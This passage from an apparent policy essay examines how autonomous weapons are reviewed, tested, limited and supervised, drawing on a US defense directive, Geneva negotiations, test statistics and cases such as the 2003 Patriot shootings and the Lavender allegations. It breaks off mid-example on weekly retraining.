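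The department can also use prototypes in tests, exercises and experiments without senior approval, since these do not count as fielding. Making a prototype available for operational use does count, so calling a weapon a prototype does not exempt it from the fielding review. The Directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. A drone bought ready-made may therefore need only the review before fielding.

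Reviewers can examine earlier choices. Their check on risks to non-targets covers the weapon's targeting logic, and the traceability principle lets them ask for the developers' records. They can also withhold approval until the developers retrain the model. But the checks specific to AI concern later steps, with plans reviewed before development and deployment and use reviewed before fielding. The Directive does not instruct reviewers to read the labeling instructions or ask why the developers set the threshold at 0.9.

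Suppose a company trained a drone's classifier in 2024, settling disagreements over how to label pickup trucks by majority vote, and the department reviews the drone in 2026. If the company kept the individual votes, the reviewers can find the disputed images and order new labels. If it kept only the final labels, testers will find the problem only if they happen to include similar trucks and label them more carefully. A department that buys a general-purpose language model is in a weaker position, because it may never see the training data and usually cannot make the company retrain the model. The easiest remedy would be to ask for the records when a company first offers a model, while the people who labeled the data can still explain what they did.

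### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Directive requires legal reviews anyway.

Lawyers can assess a simple bomb largely from its known effects. The effects of a weapon with a trained model also depend on the model's errors, and the consequences of those errors vary by location. In the earlier example, 98 percent of the vehicles a classifier flagged near the front line were tanks, compared with 16 percent in a district far behind it. A lawyer who saw only the front-line figure might approve the weapon for general use, while one who saw both could approve it on condition that nobody uses it to search rear areas.

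The scope of the duty is still under discussion. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, examines whether the duty binds all states as customary law, who must conduct reviews, what they must review, and when. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons to help decide which AI tools deserve scrutiny and what should trigger a review of a tool that learns.

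The drafts of the Geneva elements contained a similar duty. At the request of several states, the chair matched the clause to the wording of Article 36, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 2 September. Türkiye, which is not a party to the protocol, said the next day that it could not accept language taken from the protocol and wanted "as appropriate" restored. The United Nations transcript of 3 September shows that the United States proposed deleting "must" and India wanted the clause to refer to states' "existing" obligations. The United States and Russia opposed a separate clause on reviewing modified weapons.

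Ukraine had pointed out that membership of the protocol is a poor guide to practice, since some states outside it review weapons effectively while some parties have no review procedure. Britain saw particular value in a sentence encouraging states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 2 September. Such exchanges would help with trained models, since few lawyers have reviewed many of them.

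The adopted report kept the reviews. Türkiye stated on record that it reads this as requiring nothing new of a state outside the protocol, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September.

### What a test without failures proves

A legal review can be only as good as the test results behind it. Suppose that a weapon has an unknown probability p of attacking the wrong object in any one trial. If testers run n independent trials, the probability that they see no failures is

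(1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is high, a long series without failures is very unlikely. Testers who see such a series can therefore rule out every value of p that would make its probability less than 5 percent. The largest value they cannot rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

After 100 faultless trials, the failure rate could still be 3 percent. At that rate, a force that used the weapon 5,000 times might make 150 wrong attacks. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. At 20 live trials a day, 30,000 would take more than four years.

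To have a good chance of passing, the weapon also needs a true failure rate well below the target rate. A weapon with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only 5 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a weapon with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

The formula assumes the trials are independent, and images from the same video are not. If a model mistakes a truck for a tank in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next. The STORE footage mentioned earlier provided 3,316 test frames from at most 80 videos. A detector that made no mistakes on them would appear to have a failure rate below 0.1 percent. If each video counts as one trial, the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 4 percent.

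The bound also holds only for conditions like those in the trials. If 300 of 30,000 faultless trials took place in snow, the bound for snow alone is 3/300, or 1 percent. If half of all attacks in the next war take place in snow, the perfect trial record is compatible with an overall failure rate of about 1 in 200, or 50 times the target. An enemy can raise the failure rate further by looking for conditions that the testers left out.

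These figures assume that testers know only the number of failures. Engineers who understand how a device works can rule out some failures without staging thousands of trials. They can reason this way about a drone's casing, fuse and hand-written engagement logic, but much less about a neural network, because nobody wrote the rule it follows.

### The argument over simulations

Simulation is the obvious way to get 30,000 trials, because a computer can run them overnight with weather, traffic and decoys that no test range could offer. The Directive calls for automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible" when testers check changes to a weapon's software.

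Stop Killer Robots cautioned the Geneva delegates in March 2026 about testing based on "realistic simulations", arguing that simulation cannot fully characterize a complex system. The same arithmetic supports this objection. If testers stage 200 live trials and the simulator reproduces every result, it could still disagree with reality in 1.5 percent of cases (3/200). Even if 30,000 more simulated trials then go perfectly, the real failure rate could still be about 1.5 percent. Unless testers have other reasons to trust the simulator, the number of live trials limits how low a failure rate they can demonstrate.

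Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving that none exist. When a simulated drone attacks an ambulance, testers can try to reproduce the error on a test range, and developers can correct its cause before anyone uses the real weapon.

The ICRC said the July draft of the Geneva elements called for testing that included "realistic and variable operational environments", which it considered essential. On 2 September the chair explained that earlier changes to the clause were meant to limit testing to simulations, so that no battlefield would become a testing ground. His latest version dropped "realistic" because it was unclear what a realistic simulation was.

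Mexico and Australia wanted the word restored. Mexico argued that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Australia argued that realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgment. Ukraine called evaluations based on such simulations pivotal and thought they had to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain replied that simulation might not always be necessary if a state could establish a weapon's performance by other means.

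Utrecht University noticed that the draft had also lost the word "variable". Without it, a state could satisfy the clause by testing a weapon in a few environments unlike those where it would use the weapon. The university proposed testing in "representative and anticipated operational environments", with simulation as one possible method. The ICRC had also suggested a reference to representativeness, which Mexico was willing to accept. For trained models, this requirement is more useful than realism, because a simulation can be realistic in detail and still leave out conditions the weapon would meet in use, such as snow.

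Russia's proposal of 2 September had left out "realistic", but by 3 September even Russia was suggesting "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments". That wording would have covered both concerns reasonably well, provided that the state correctly predicted where the weapon would be used.

### How predictable and reliable is enough

A weapon is reliable if it rarely fails, and predictable if people can tell beforehand what it will do. A drone that never reacts to motorcycles is predictable in that respect, even if its makers wanted it to detect them. A drone that hits the wrong vehicle once in 10,000 attacks is very reliable, although nobody can say which attack will go wrong.

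The July draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The chair then removed "adequately", which he thought ambiguous, and extended the predictability requirement to the weapon's effects. After several delegations objected, his draft of 3 September restored "adequately" for reliability but not for predictability. Türkiye responded that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, including a human operator.

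Pakistan agreed that absolute predictability is impossible, but defended the concept of predictability. It had argued the day before that people can judge whether an attack will comply with the law only if they can anticipate what the weapon will do, and that their judgment means little unless the weapon consistently behaves as they anticipate. Switzerland likewise asked how a state could assess collateral damage if it could not predict a weapon's effects.

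The United States and Israel preferred to delete the whole subparagraph. Israel found it unclear what standards the terms, especially "traceable", set and how they related to IHL. The United States was willing to work with the concepts but wanted the text to state that such measures serve compliance with IHL. Pakistan and Ireland were open to that idea. Russia had said it could not agree to terms without knowing what they meant. The University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly.

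Türkiye was right about guarantees, since the upper bound on a weapon's failure rate, 3/n, never reaches zero however many trials the weapon passes. But testers cannot know from "adequately" alone when to stop. Australia proposed a better standard, that a system must be predictable enough to inform the human judgment on which its lawful use depends. Testers could apply it by checking whether their results allow a commander to estimate the likely civilian harm in a particular kind of area.

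The adopted report contains none of these terms. It still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects. By Pakistan's reasoning, this implies some predictability, because nobody can understand effects they cannot anticipate. But this requirement gives purchasers and reviewers no explicit standard of reliability to cite.

Russia had also proposed restoring a sentence from the group's 2019 report, under which states must consider risks to civilians during design, development, testing and deployment. They would also consider other risks as appropriate, including unintended engagements and loss of control. The sentence would have covered the period when developers train a model, but the adopted elements do not mention design and development.

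### Reviews and testing capacity since 2025

The Directive does not require the department to publish its approvals, refusals or waivers, and there appears to be no official public count of completed senior reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether the procedure has ever stopped a weapon or made a developer retrain a model. There may have been few reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, but stresses that American policy does not prohibit them.

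In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support, saying some of its work was redundant. Under the Directive, the office still has to oversee test standards, evaluate the weapons it oversees and help decide when changed conditions call for new tests. With half the staff, it must examine fewer weapons or examine them less closely. The services may test just as carefully, but they also want the weapons they are testing.

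Hegseth has also shortened the process for getting new equipment to units. In July 2025 he allowed colonels and Navy captains to buy and test small drones, including 3D-printed prototypes. The following month he created Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which can approve up to $50 million per initiative, to speed up the purchase of defenses against drones. In December he signed guidance that gave commanders of bases in the United States more freedom to act against drones.

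Many counter-drone weapons fit the Directive's exemptions, because drones are materiel and can attack suddenly or in large numbers. If an operator supervises the weapon and it defends a staffed base, the department can field it without senior review. That is sensible when a swarm is approaching and a delay would get people killed. But a small attack drone is easier to confuse with a bird or a hobbyist's drone than an anti-ship missile is with an airliner, so classifying targets is harder for these weapons than for Phalanx. Testers would need to include the birds and civilian aircraft found around each kind of base.

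The January 2026 memo that ordered "all lawful uses" clauses also listed testing and certification among the obstacles to adopting AI quickly, and provided for waivers of requirements that do not come from statute. The senior reviews are not required by statute, but it is unclear whether they can be waived under the memo, because the Directive allows only the Deputy Secretary to waive them.

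## Limits and supervision while the weapon is in use

Once a unit has an approved weapon, people can control it in two ways. Before activation, a commander can limit what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. During the attack, an operator can watch the weapon and stop the attack. The limits apply even when nobody is watching, but they depend on what the commander knew before activation. An operator can respond to later changes, but only if they notice the changes in time to act.

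### Target, area, time and number

The Department of Defense Directive requires weapons to stay within the time, area and other limits that their commanders and operators intend. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get input from the operator. The Directive sets no maximum for any of these limits, so a ten-minute search and a ten-hour search can both comply.

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS called for restrictions on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out autonomously. Another clause called for a "defined perimeter" and for use against military objects only. By July 2026 the draft no longer restricted the weapons to objects that are military by nature, and the ICRC complained about this change. The other limits were still in paragraph 36 when the final session opened, according to Human Rights Watch's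 *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch did not include them when it listed the session's cuts a few days later, so they probably survived in some form.

Take the drone from the earlier examples, which wrongly flags 1 percent of civilian trucks. If it scores each truck once, the expected number of false alarms is

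E = f · (ρA + vT),

where f is the false-alarm rate, A the search area, ρ the number of civilian trucks per square kilometer at the start, v the number that drive into the area each hour, and T the length of the search in hours. With 10 trucks per square kilometer, an area of 100 square kilometers holds 1,000 trucks, which means 10 false alarms before any new truck arrives. An area of 4 square kilometers holds 40 trucks and produces 0.4 false alarms. If another 30 trucks drive in every hour, a six-hour search of the small area raises the figure to 2.2, and a 20-minute search raises it to only 0.5. The commander has cut the false alarms from more than 10 to 0.5 without anyone touching the model.

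A limit on the number of engagements caps how many wrong attacks a weapon can make, but it doesn't make each attack more likely to be right. A drone with one warhead can make at most one wrong attack, but if it attacks the first object it flags near the port in the earlier example, it will still hit a civilian truck more than two-thirds of the time.

The limit on target type is the weakest of the four when the classifier is wrong, because the classifier enforces it. If the classifier mistakes a truck for an air-defense vehicle, the software treats the truck as a permitted target. The clock, the navigation system and the counter enforce the other three limits, and they work no matter how badly the classifier misreads its images.

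| Limit | What enforces it | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | The trained model | Rules out whole classes of object | The model puts an object in the wrong class |
| Area | Navigation | Fewer civilian objects within reach | Civilians enter the area; jamming or false signals lead the weapon astray |
| Time | A clock | Less time for the situation to change | The situation changes sooner than expected |
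| Number of engagements | A counter, or the number of warheads | A cap on wrong attacks | Each attack is as likely to be wrong as before |

### Changes after activation

Suppose a commander sees no civilians near a target, but on average one family an hour moves into the buildings around it and stays. If the families arrive independently, the chance that none has arrived after t hours is e^(−t), which is 92 percent after five minutes, 37 percent after an hour and 5 percent after three hours. A drone that can circle for three hours may therefore attack after families have moved in, even if it keeps to its assigned area and target type.

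The Directive's rule that a weapon must stop or request operator input helps only when the weapon can measure what has gone wrong, and much of what a commander intends is never entered as a setting. For example, a drone can stop when its time runs out, but it cannot respond to people on a street its commander assumed was empty unless someone has given it a detector for people and a rule for what to do when it finds them.

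An object's legal status can also change while its appearance stays the same, as when a bus drops off the soldiers it was carrying. Restricting the weapon to objects that are military by nature would remove most of this problem but not all of it, because a tank looks much the same from above after its crew has decided to surrender.

Deactivation is meant to be a backup for situations the limits don't cover. The December draft called for weapons that people can deactivate in a timely manner "and/or" that destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. Because of the "or", a state could comply with a timer alone. A timer stops a drone from searching for targets after the battle has moved on, but it doesn't protect a family that arrives a minute before the attack. Where a weapon destroys itself also matters, because a drone that does so above an apartment block can kill the people inside.

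### What a supervisor needs

To call off a wrong attack, a supervisor needs information about the target and its surroundings, an understanding of what the weapon is about to do, enough time, and a working link to the weapon. A supervisor who receives only a cropped picture of the flagged vehicle cannot see a school next to it. If the supervisor does not know that the classifier confuses excavators with tanks, they have no reason to check a construction site more carefully.

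An earlier Geneva draft required a weapon's effects to be explainable "to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch objected to the clause's removal because it considered such qualities essential to meaningful human control. The reference to users was useful because a technical file that satisfies an auditor is little help to an operator who has fifteen seconds to make a decision.

Time is the easiest of the four to calculate. Suppose that a defensive weapon engages 12 targets a minute, one every 5 seconds, and that a proper check takes 15 seconds. One person can check 60/15 = 4 targets a minute, so 8 out of 12 go unchecked. In general, r engagements a minute and c seconds per check require

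n = r · c / 60

supervisors, which here is three. Even three would have no slack. If targets come in bursts, as they do in a real attack, a queue builds up that the supervisors never work off.

If a supervisor has time to check only 4 of 12 targets a minute, the consequences depend on the weapon's design. If the weapon fires unless somebody objects, 8 attacks a minute go ahead without a check. If it waits for approval, 8 incoming missiles or drones a minute go unanswered. The supervisor can also get through all 12 by spending 5 seconds on each, and the records will then show a human decision for every shot.

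An engagement can be too short for an override. A drone that begins its dive 600 meters from the target at 50 meters per second arrives in 12 seconds, so a supervisor who starts a 15-second check when the dive begins finishes it 3 seconds after the explosion. The Directive's definition of operator-supervised weapons calls for an override that works in time. For this drone, that would mean alerting the operator well before the dive or giving the drone a way to turn away late in the dive.

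### The Patriot shootings of 2003

None of the four requirements was met when a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War. The aircraft was returning from a mission, and both crew members were killed. The Patriot is an American air-defense system whose software tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and recommends or carries out the launch.

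Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder, which should have identified it, was not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had.

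The crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the board, Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognizing false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The human in the loop fired because the software had already misidentified the target.

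On 24 March the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, and nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

In a January 2005 report summary, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, noted that Patriot identified friend and foe poorly and that air-defense units lacked shared information. It also described a largely automatic operating procedure, with operators who had been taught to trust the software. The coalition had flown 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, so friendly flights far outnumbered threats. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false detections alongside the nine real missiles.

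The board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as confirmed successes and the ninth as a probable one, and accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for the automatic procedure. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control in more complicated conditions. This recommendation is sensible, and it suggests that commanders should choose the right amount of supervision for each situation.

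Engineers had chosen the criteria that Patriot's software used, so investigators could read them and see that they were too broad. A crew using a neural network would have the same minute to decide, but investigators would be less likely to find out why an error occurred.

### Automation bias

The Patriot crews' trust in their system is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid. When the aid wrongly prompted them to act, they did so about 65 percent of the time, even though their instruments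 showed that it was wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn tested something closer to a military decision in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too heavily, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and whether the adviser's description made it sound competent also mattered.

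The survey respondents were members of the public, with no lives at stake and no superior waiting for an answer, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would make mistakes. The shape of the curve is more useful because it implies that a short introductory course on AI could leave operators in the range where people trust AI too much.

A simple measure separates judgment from mere approval. Let R_w be the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects, and R_r the share of correct ones. The check adds something only if

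R_w − R_r

is well above zero. Suppose a model recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer who rejects 8 of the wrong ones leaves 2. A reviewer who rejects 5 percent of everything, regardless of whether it is right, leaves 9.5 on average and also loses 4.5 valid targets. Both reviewers looked at every case. The approval rate alone reveals nothing either, since somebody who approves 100 correct recommendations out of 100 has made no mistake.

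### Brief checks in Gaza, and the pace of strikes on Iran

The best-known allegation that people approved targets without exercising judgment concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said officers had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each target before a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

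The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. Outsiders have not been able to determine which account is correct because the records of the system and of individual strikes are not public.

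If the officers' description is accurate, the content of the check was as much of a problem as its length. Confirming that a target is a man can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not the most worrying error, a male civilian who resembles a militant in the data. An officer could spend twenty minutes on the same question and reject no more of these civilians. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days.

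As the officers described it, Lavender only recommended targets for people to attack, so neither the Directive's nor the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon would cover it. The people using it had all the formal authority that supporters of a human in the loop ask for.

The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 again raised the question of whether people can check targets carefully when strikes come quickly. AI-enabled targeting reportedly made possible 13,000 American strikes in the first 38 days, according to a commentary in Fair Observer. That is an average of 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. This pace doesn't show that the checks were hasty, because many people can check targets at the same time. If each strike took one hour of an analyst's time, 29 analysts on 12-hour shifts could handle the load. Judging the quality of the checks would require knowing how many people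 did them, what they could see and how often they rejected a target.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes American practice as leaving the final decision to a person, with AI helping to detect, identify or rank targets. This description identifies who had authority but leaves open whether they used it, which is the question the Gaza reporting raised.

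### Drones that lose their link

Supervision ends when the communications link fails, and an enemy has good reason to disrupt it. Designers have to decide beforehand what the weapon will do if that happens. It can break off its mission by returning, landing or destroying itself, finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, or search for its own targets. Breaking off is usually the safest choice for civilians, but it lets anybody with a strong enough jammer defeat the weapon.

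Weapons now ordinarily finish the attack on a chosen target without an operator. Small Wars Journal calls operating without a constant live link fairly common in Ukraine. A well-documented example is the operation of 1 June 2025, in which Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and attacked bombers at several air bases. According to the SBU, operators flew the drones by hand with help from AI, and some drones that lost their signal continued on their own along a planned route to a designated target. Russia acknowledged fires among aircraft at two bases and said it had repelled the other attacks. It is unknown how many drones finished without an operator, and the account of the software comes only from the SBU.

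If that account is correct, the operation is a good example of control without constant supervision. The targets were bombers, which are military by nature and do not quickly lose that status. They stood on military airfields with few civilians nearby. Each drone could explode only once and could fly for only minutes. An operator watching the last seconds of the flight could have corrected a poor aim, but would have learned little more about whether the attack was lawful.

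Under the Directive, a drone that finishes an attack on an aircraft chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous, but one that starts looking for new targets when the link drops is not. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this requirement and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure. A drone designed to search for its own targets after losing its link would still need the senior reviews unless exempt, but the reviewing officials must now ask about lost links on their own initiative.

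Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), summarizing a New Scientist article by Matthew Sparkes, describes a reported Ukrainian test in 2024 in which drones attacked without any human input. Ten quadcopters flew toward the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They cut their own communications link, used onboard AI to search for targets and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

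The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. In August 2026, UN News still described reports of fully autonomous drones in battle as unconfirmed, in an article carried by Counter-IED Report as *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Ukraine officially denies fielding such weapons. It bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. However, officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defense companies.

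If the test happened as described, it had some limits. Ten drones could make at most ten attacks, their batteries limited their range, and the commander had presumably chosen a place where only soldiers were likely to be. But the instruction to destroy everything encountered set no limit on the type of target. A wounded or surrendering soldier, a medic or a villager who had stayed behind would all have counted as targets, and no one could have called the drones back, so control depended on the commander being right about who was there.

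Russia's long-range attacks on Kyiv show both responses to jamming, strengthening the link to the operator and doing without one. In *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Moroziuk (October 2026) described Russian long-range drones with cameras that use mesh networks to hit the city precisely. In a mesh network, each drone relays signals for the others, so a drone far from its operator can stay connected. The operator can use such a link to abort an attack as well as to aim it, but whether they abort depends on their intentions.

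By early December the concern had shifted to drones that need no link. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelenskyy, as saying that two layers of electronic defense over Kyiv block drones guided by satellite or radio, but autonomous ones still get through. Stanovych (2026) reports in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* that Beskrestnov also said drones knocked off target over the city now strike wherever they happen to be.

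"Autonomous" can describe how a drone navigates or how it selects a target. A drone that finds its way by comparing camera images with a map has autonomous navigation, but it may be flying to coordinates that a person entered. A drone that picks out a building or vehicle by itself is an autonomous weapon in the sense of the Directive and the Geneva elements. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia has drones and cruise missiles with autonomous navigation, and that some of its designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. It is unclear how many of the drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December selected their targets without an operator. Beskrestnov speaks for one side in the war, and Russia denies that it targets civilians.

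If his description is right, the drones fail the test that the Directive sets for American weapons. A weapon off its route can no longer complete the engagement its commander intended, so it would have to break off or request input. Breaking off over a city would also be dangerous, because the drone would come down with a live warhead. A designer who takes the rule seriously would have to add a way to disarm the warhead before the crash.

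### Rules on interfaces and automation bias

The Directive requires the interface between a weapon and its operator to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions the operator will take and which the weapon will take. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

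A screen that displayed "anti-radiation missile" to the Patriot crew, with a clearly marked launch button, could have met all three requirements. The crew had no indication that the classification rested on broad criteria, that the friend-or-foe check had failed for reasons unrelated to hostility, or that waiting a little might change the classification. "Status" most naturally means whether the weapon is armed, tracking or out of order. The separate requirement that technologies be explainable by relevant personnel comes closer to covering the information the crew lacked, but, as with data sources, the relevant person could be an engineer.

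The Geneva draft of December called for "understandable human-machine interfaces" without further detail. It also called on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The Directive never names automation bias, but covers it by listing faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. Neither text specifies what testers should look for.

On this evidence, a rule on interfaces addresses the smaller part of the problem. The Patriot crew had been trained to trust the system and had a minute to decide. If the officers in the Gaza report described their work correctly, they had 20 seconds for each check, and the question they had to answer could not expose the likely error. A better interface would not have given either group more time or a different task. To change those conditions, a rule would have to cover how many targets one person may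 handle and what each check must establish.

Testers could check this during the demonstrations that the Directive requires before fielding. They could mix known errors into a realistic stream of targets, at the pace expected in combat, and measure R_w − R_r. They could repeat the test after some weeks of use, when the weapon has been right many times in a row and reviewers have had time to grow more trusting of it. Even if its reviewers are certified, a unit that rejects wrong targets no more often than correct ones would need more people, more time or tighter limits.

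Türkiye stated before the adoption that references to control and human judgment should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. That reading is reasonable for a drone sent against a parked bomber, but much harder to defend for one that circles over a town for three hours, where an operator may be the only person who could notice that a market has opened. Small Wars Journal recommends that the department specify when people can and cannot be taken out of the loop, especially where an enemy is jamming communications. Such guidance could allow a longer and wider search while an operator is watching, but restrict the weapon to the already chosen target once the link is lost.

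Commanders can also match the limits to the supervisors they have. If a single supervisor needs 15 seconds per check, the commander can cap the weapon at four engagements a minute. This cap does little harm when a drone is looking for trucks near a town, because a truck missed now can be attacked later. But if a ship faced 12 missiles a minute, the cap would let eight through, so the commander would be right to remove it and rely on a clear stretch of sea, a short period of automatic fire and a model that only has to find missiles.

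## Retraining and software updates after fielding

Test results and approvals apply to the version of the model that people examined. Once a weapon is in use, its cameras record new vehicles, weather and enemy deception, and developers can train the next version on that footage. An operator's decision in one attack can, through retraining, affect what the weapon attacks a month later.

If developers use operators' approvals as training labels, an operator who approves a strike on a pickup truck also labels the truck as a target, perhaps without knowing it. If operators approve nearly everything without checking, most of the model's mistakes will be labeled as correct in the next training set, and the new version will give similar vehicles higher scores as targets.

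### Four kinds of change

When a model is periodically retrained on battlefield data, people choose the footage, label it and approve the release of the new version. They have time to study the images and compare the new version with the old one. Drones that the enemy jams send back less video than drones that keep their radio link, so the data may underrepresent the most heavily defended areas. If annotators look only at objects the model flagged, they never see the tanks it missed. They also may not learn whether a destroyed truck was military, because nobody on their side can reach the wreck.

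Developers can also replace the underlying model, for instance with a newer type of neural network. The person who approves the replacement usually sees test scores for both models, but models with equal scores can make very different errors. If each misjudges 5 percent of the test images, with no overlap, they disagree on 10 percent. An operator who had learned to distrust the old model near construction sites then has to learn where the new one fails.

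A weapon that adapts during a mission changes its own parameters in flight. There is no annotator on board, so the software may have to treat the model's own output as the label. A simple version updates the parameters θ after each image x by

θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(f_θ(x), ŷ),

where ŷ is the label the model has just given the image, L the penalty for error, ∇L the direction in which changing the parameters raises that penalty fastest, and η a small number that sets the size of the step. If the model gives an excavator a score of 0.8 for "tank" and takes that as the label, the update raises its score for similar excavators. After a few more images, the score may pass a firing threshold of 0.9. A developer wrote the learning rule and a commander activated the drone, but neither could see the parameters it would have when it attacked.

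Mission parameters can also change while the model stays the same. When a commander widens a search from 4 to 100 square kilometers, the expected number of false alarms for the drone in the earlier example rises from 0.4 to 10. The commander can see the new area on a map and may know what is there, but the software version on the screen does not change. If the drone's planning software widens the area by itself, a person finds out only if the drone reports the change and the link is working.

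### What the Directive requires after a change

The Department of Defense Directive requires new senior reviews when a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon differs "substantially" from the original in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures, and the difference puts it outside the scope of the earlier approval. These reviews take place before formal development and again before fielding. The military services must also ensure that lawyers review intended modifications.

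A separate clause requires regression testing, which checks that a new version has not broken something that worked before. Any change made after the initial operational tests must go through appropriate testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs this testing, so its extent depends partly on an office that has lost half its staff.

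The same clause provides for additional tests of each new or revised "operating state", which the glossary defines as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. On a narrow reading, the states are modes such as searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining a classifier changes which vehicles cause the drone to move from tracking to attacking, but it adds no new mode. On a broader reading, a model's parameters are also such a vector, so every retraining would create a new state. This reading has some support from the Congressional Research Service (2022), which described the 2012 version and gave machine learning as an example of a change that would require new tests. It would mean that a drone that learned in flight needed testing after every update, which is impossible during an attack.

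Before fielding, reviewers must also verify that the department has a system to monitor changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Monitoring inputs could reveal that a drone trained on summer images is now receiving mostly images of snow, but it would not by itself reveal that the model had started classifying a new kind of truck as a target, because that is a change in the output.

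The reviewers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior. If the weapon attacks excavators because its classifier mistakes them for targets, every week without a corrected version puts more construction crews at risk.

### Who decides that a change is substantial

The Directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference and does not name an official who must rule on each update. The services must submit weapons that need approval, so in practice the service that wants the update also makes the first judgment about whether it needs review. The department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise on that question, but only when a service or agency asks, and a program office with a deadline has a reason not to.

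The defense committees must receive notice within 30 days of any change to the Directive itself, and a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. An update that a service considers too small to need a new approval might not appear in that report, so Congress might not learn of it either.

### Twelve weekly versions

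Suppose reviewers approve a drone whose classifier gives pickup trucks with covered cargo an average score of 0.59 for "military vehicle". The firing threshold is 0.9, so the drone does not fire on them. The enemy then starts moving ammunition in such trucks. Operators approve strikes on some of them, the footage goes into the training set, and each weekly retraining raises the score by 0.03. The service requires a new review only if an update changes the average score of any vehicle type by more than 0.05.

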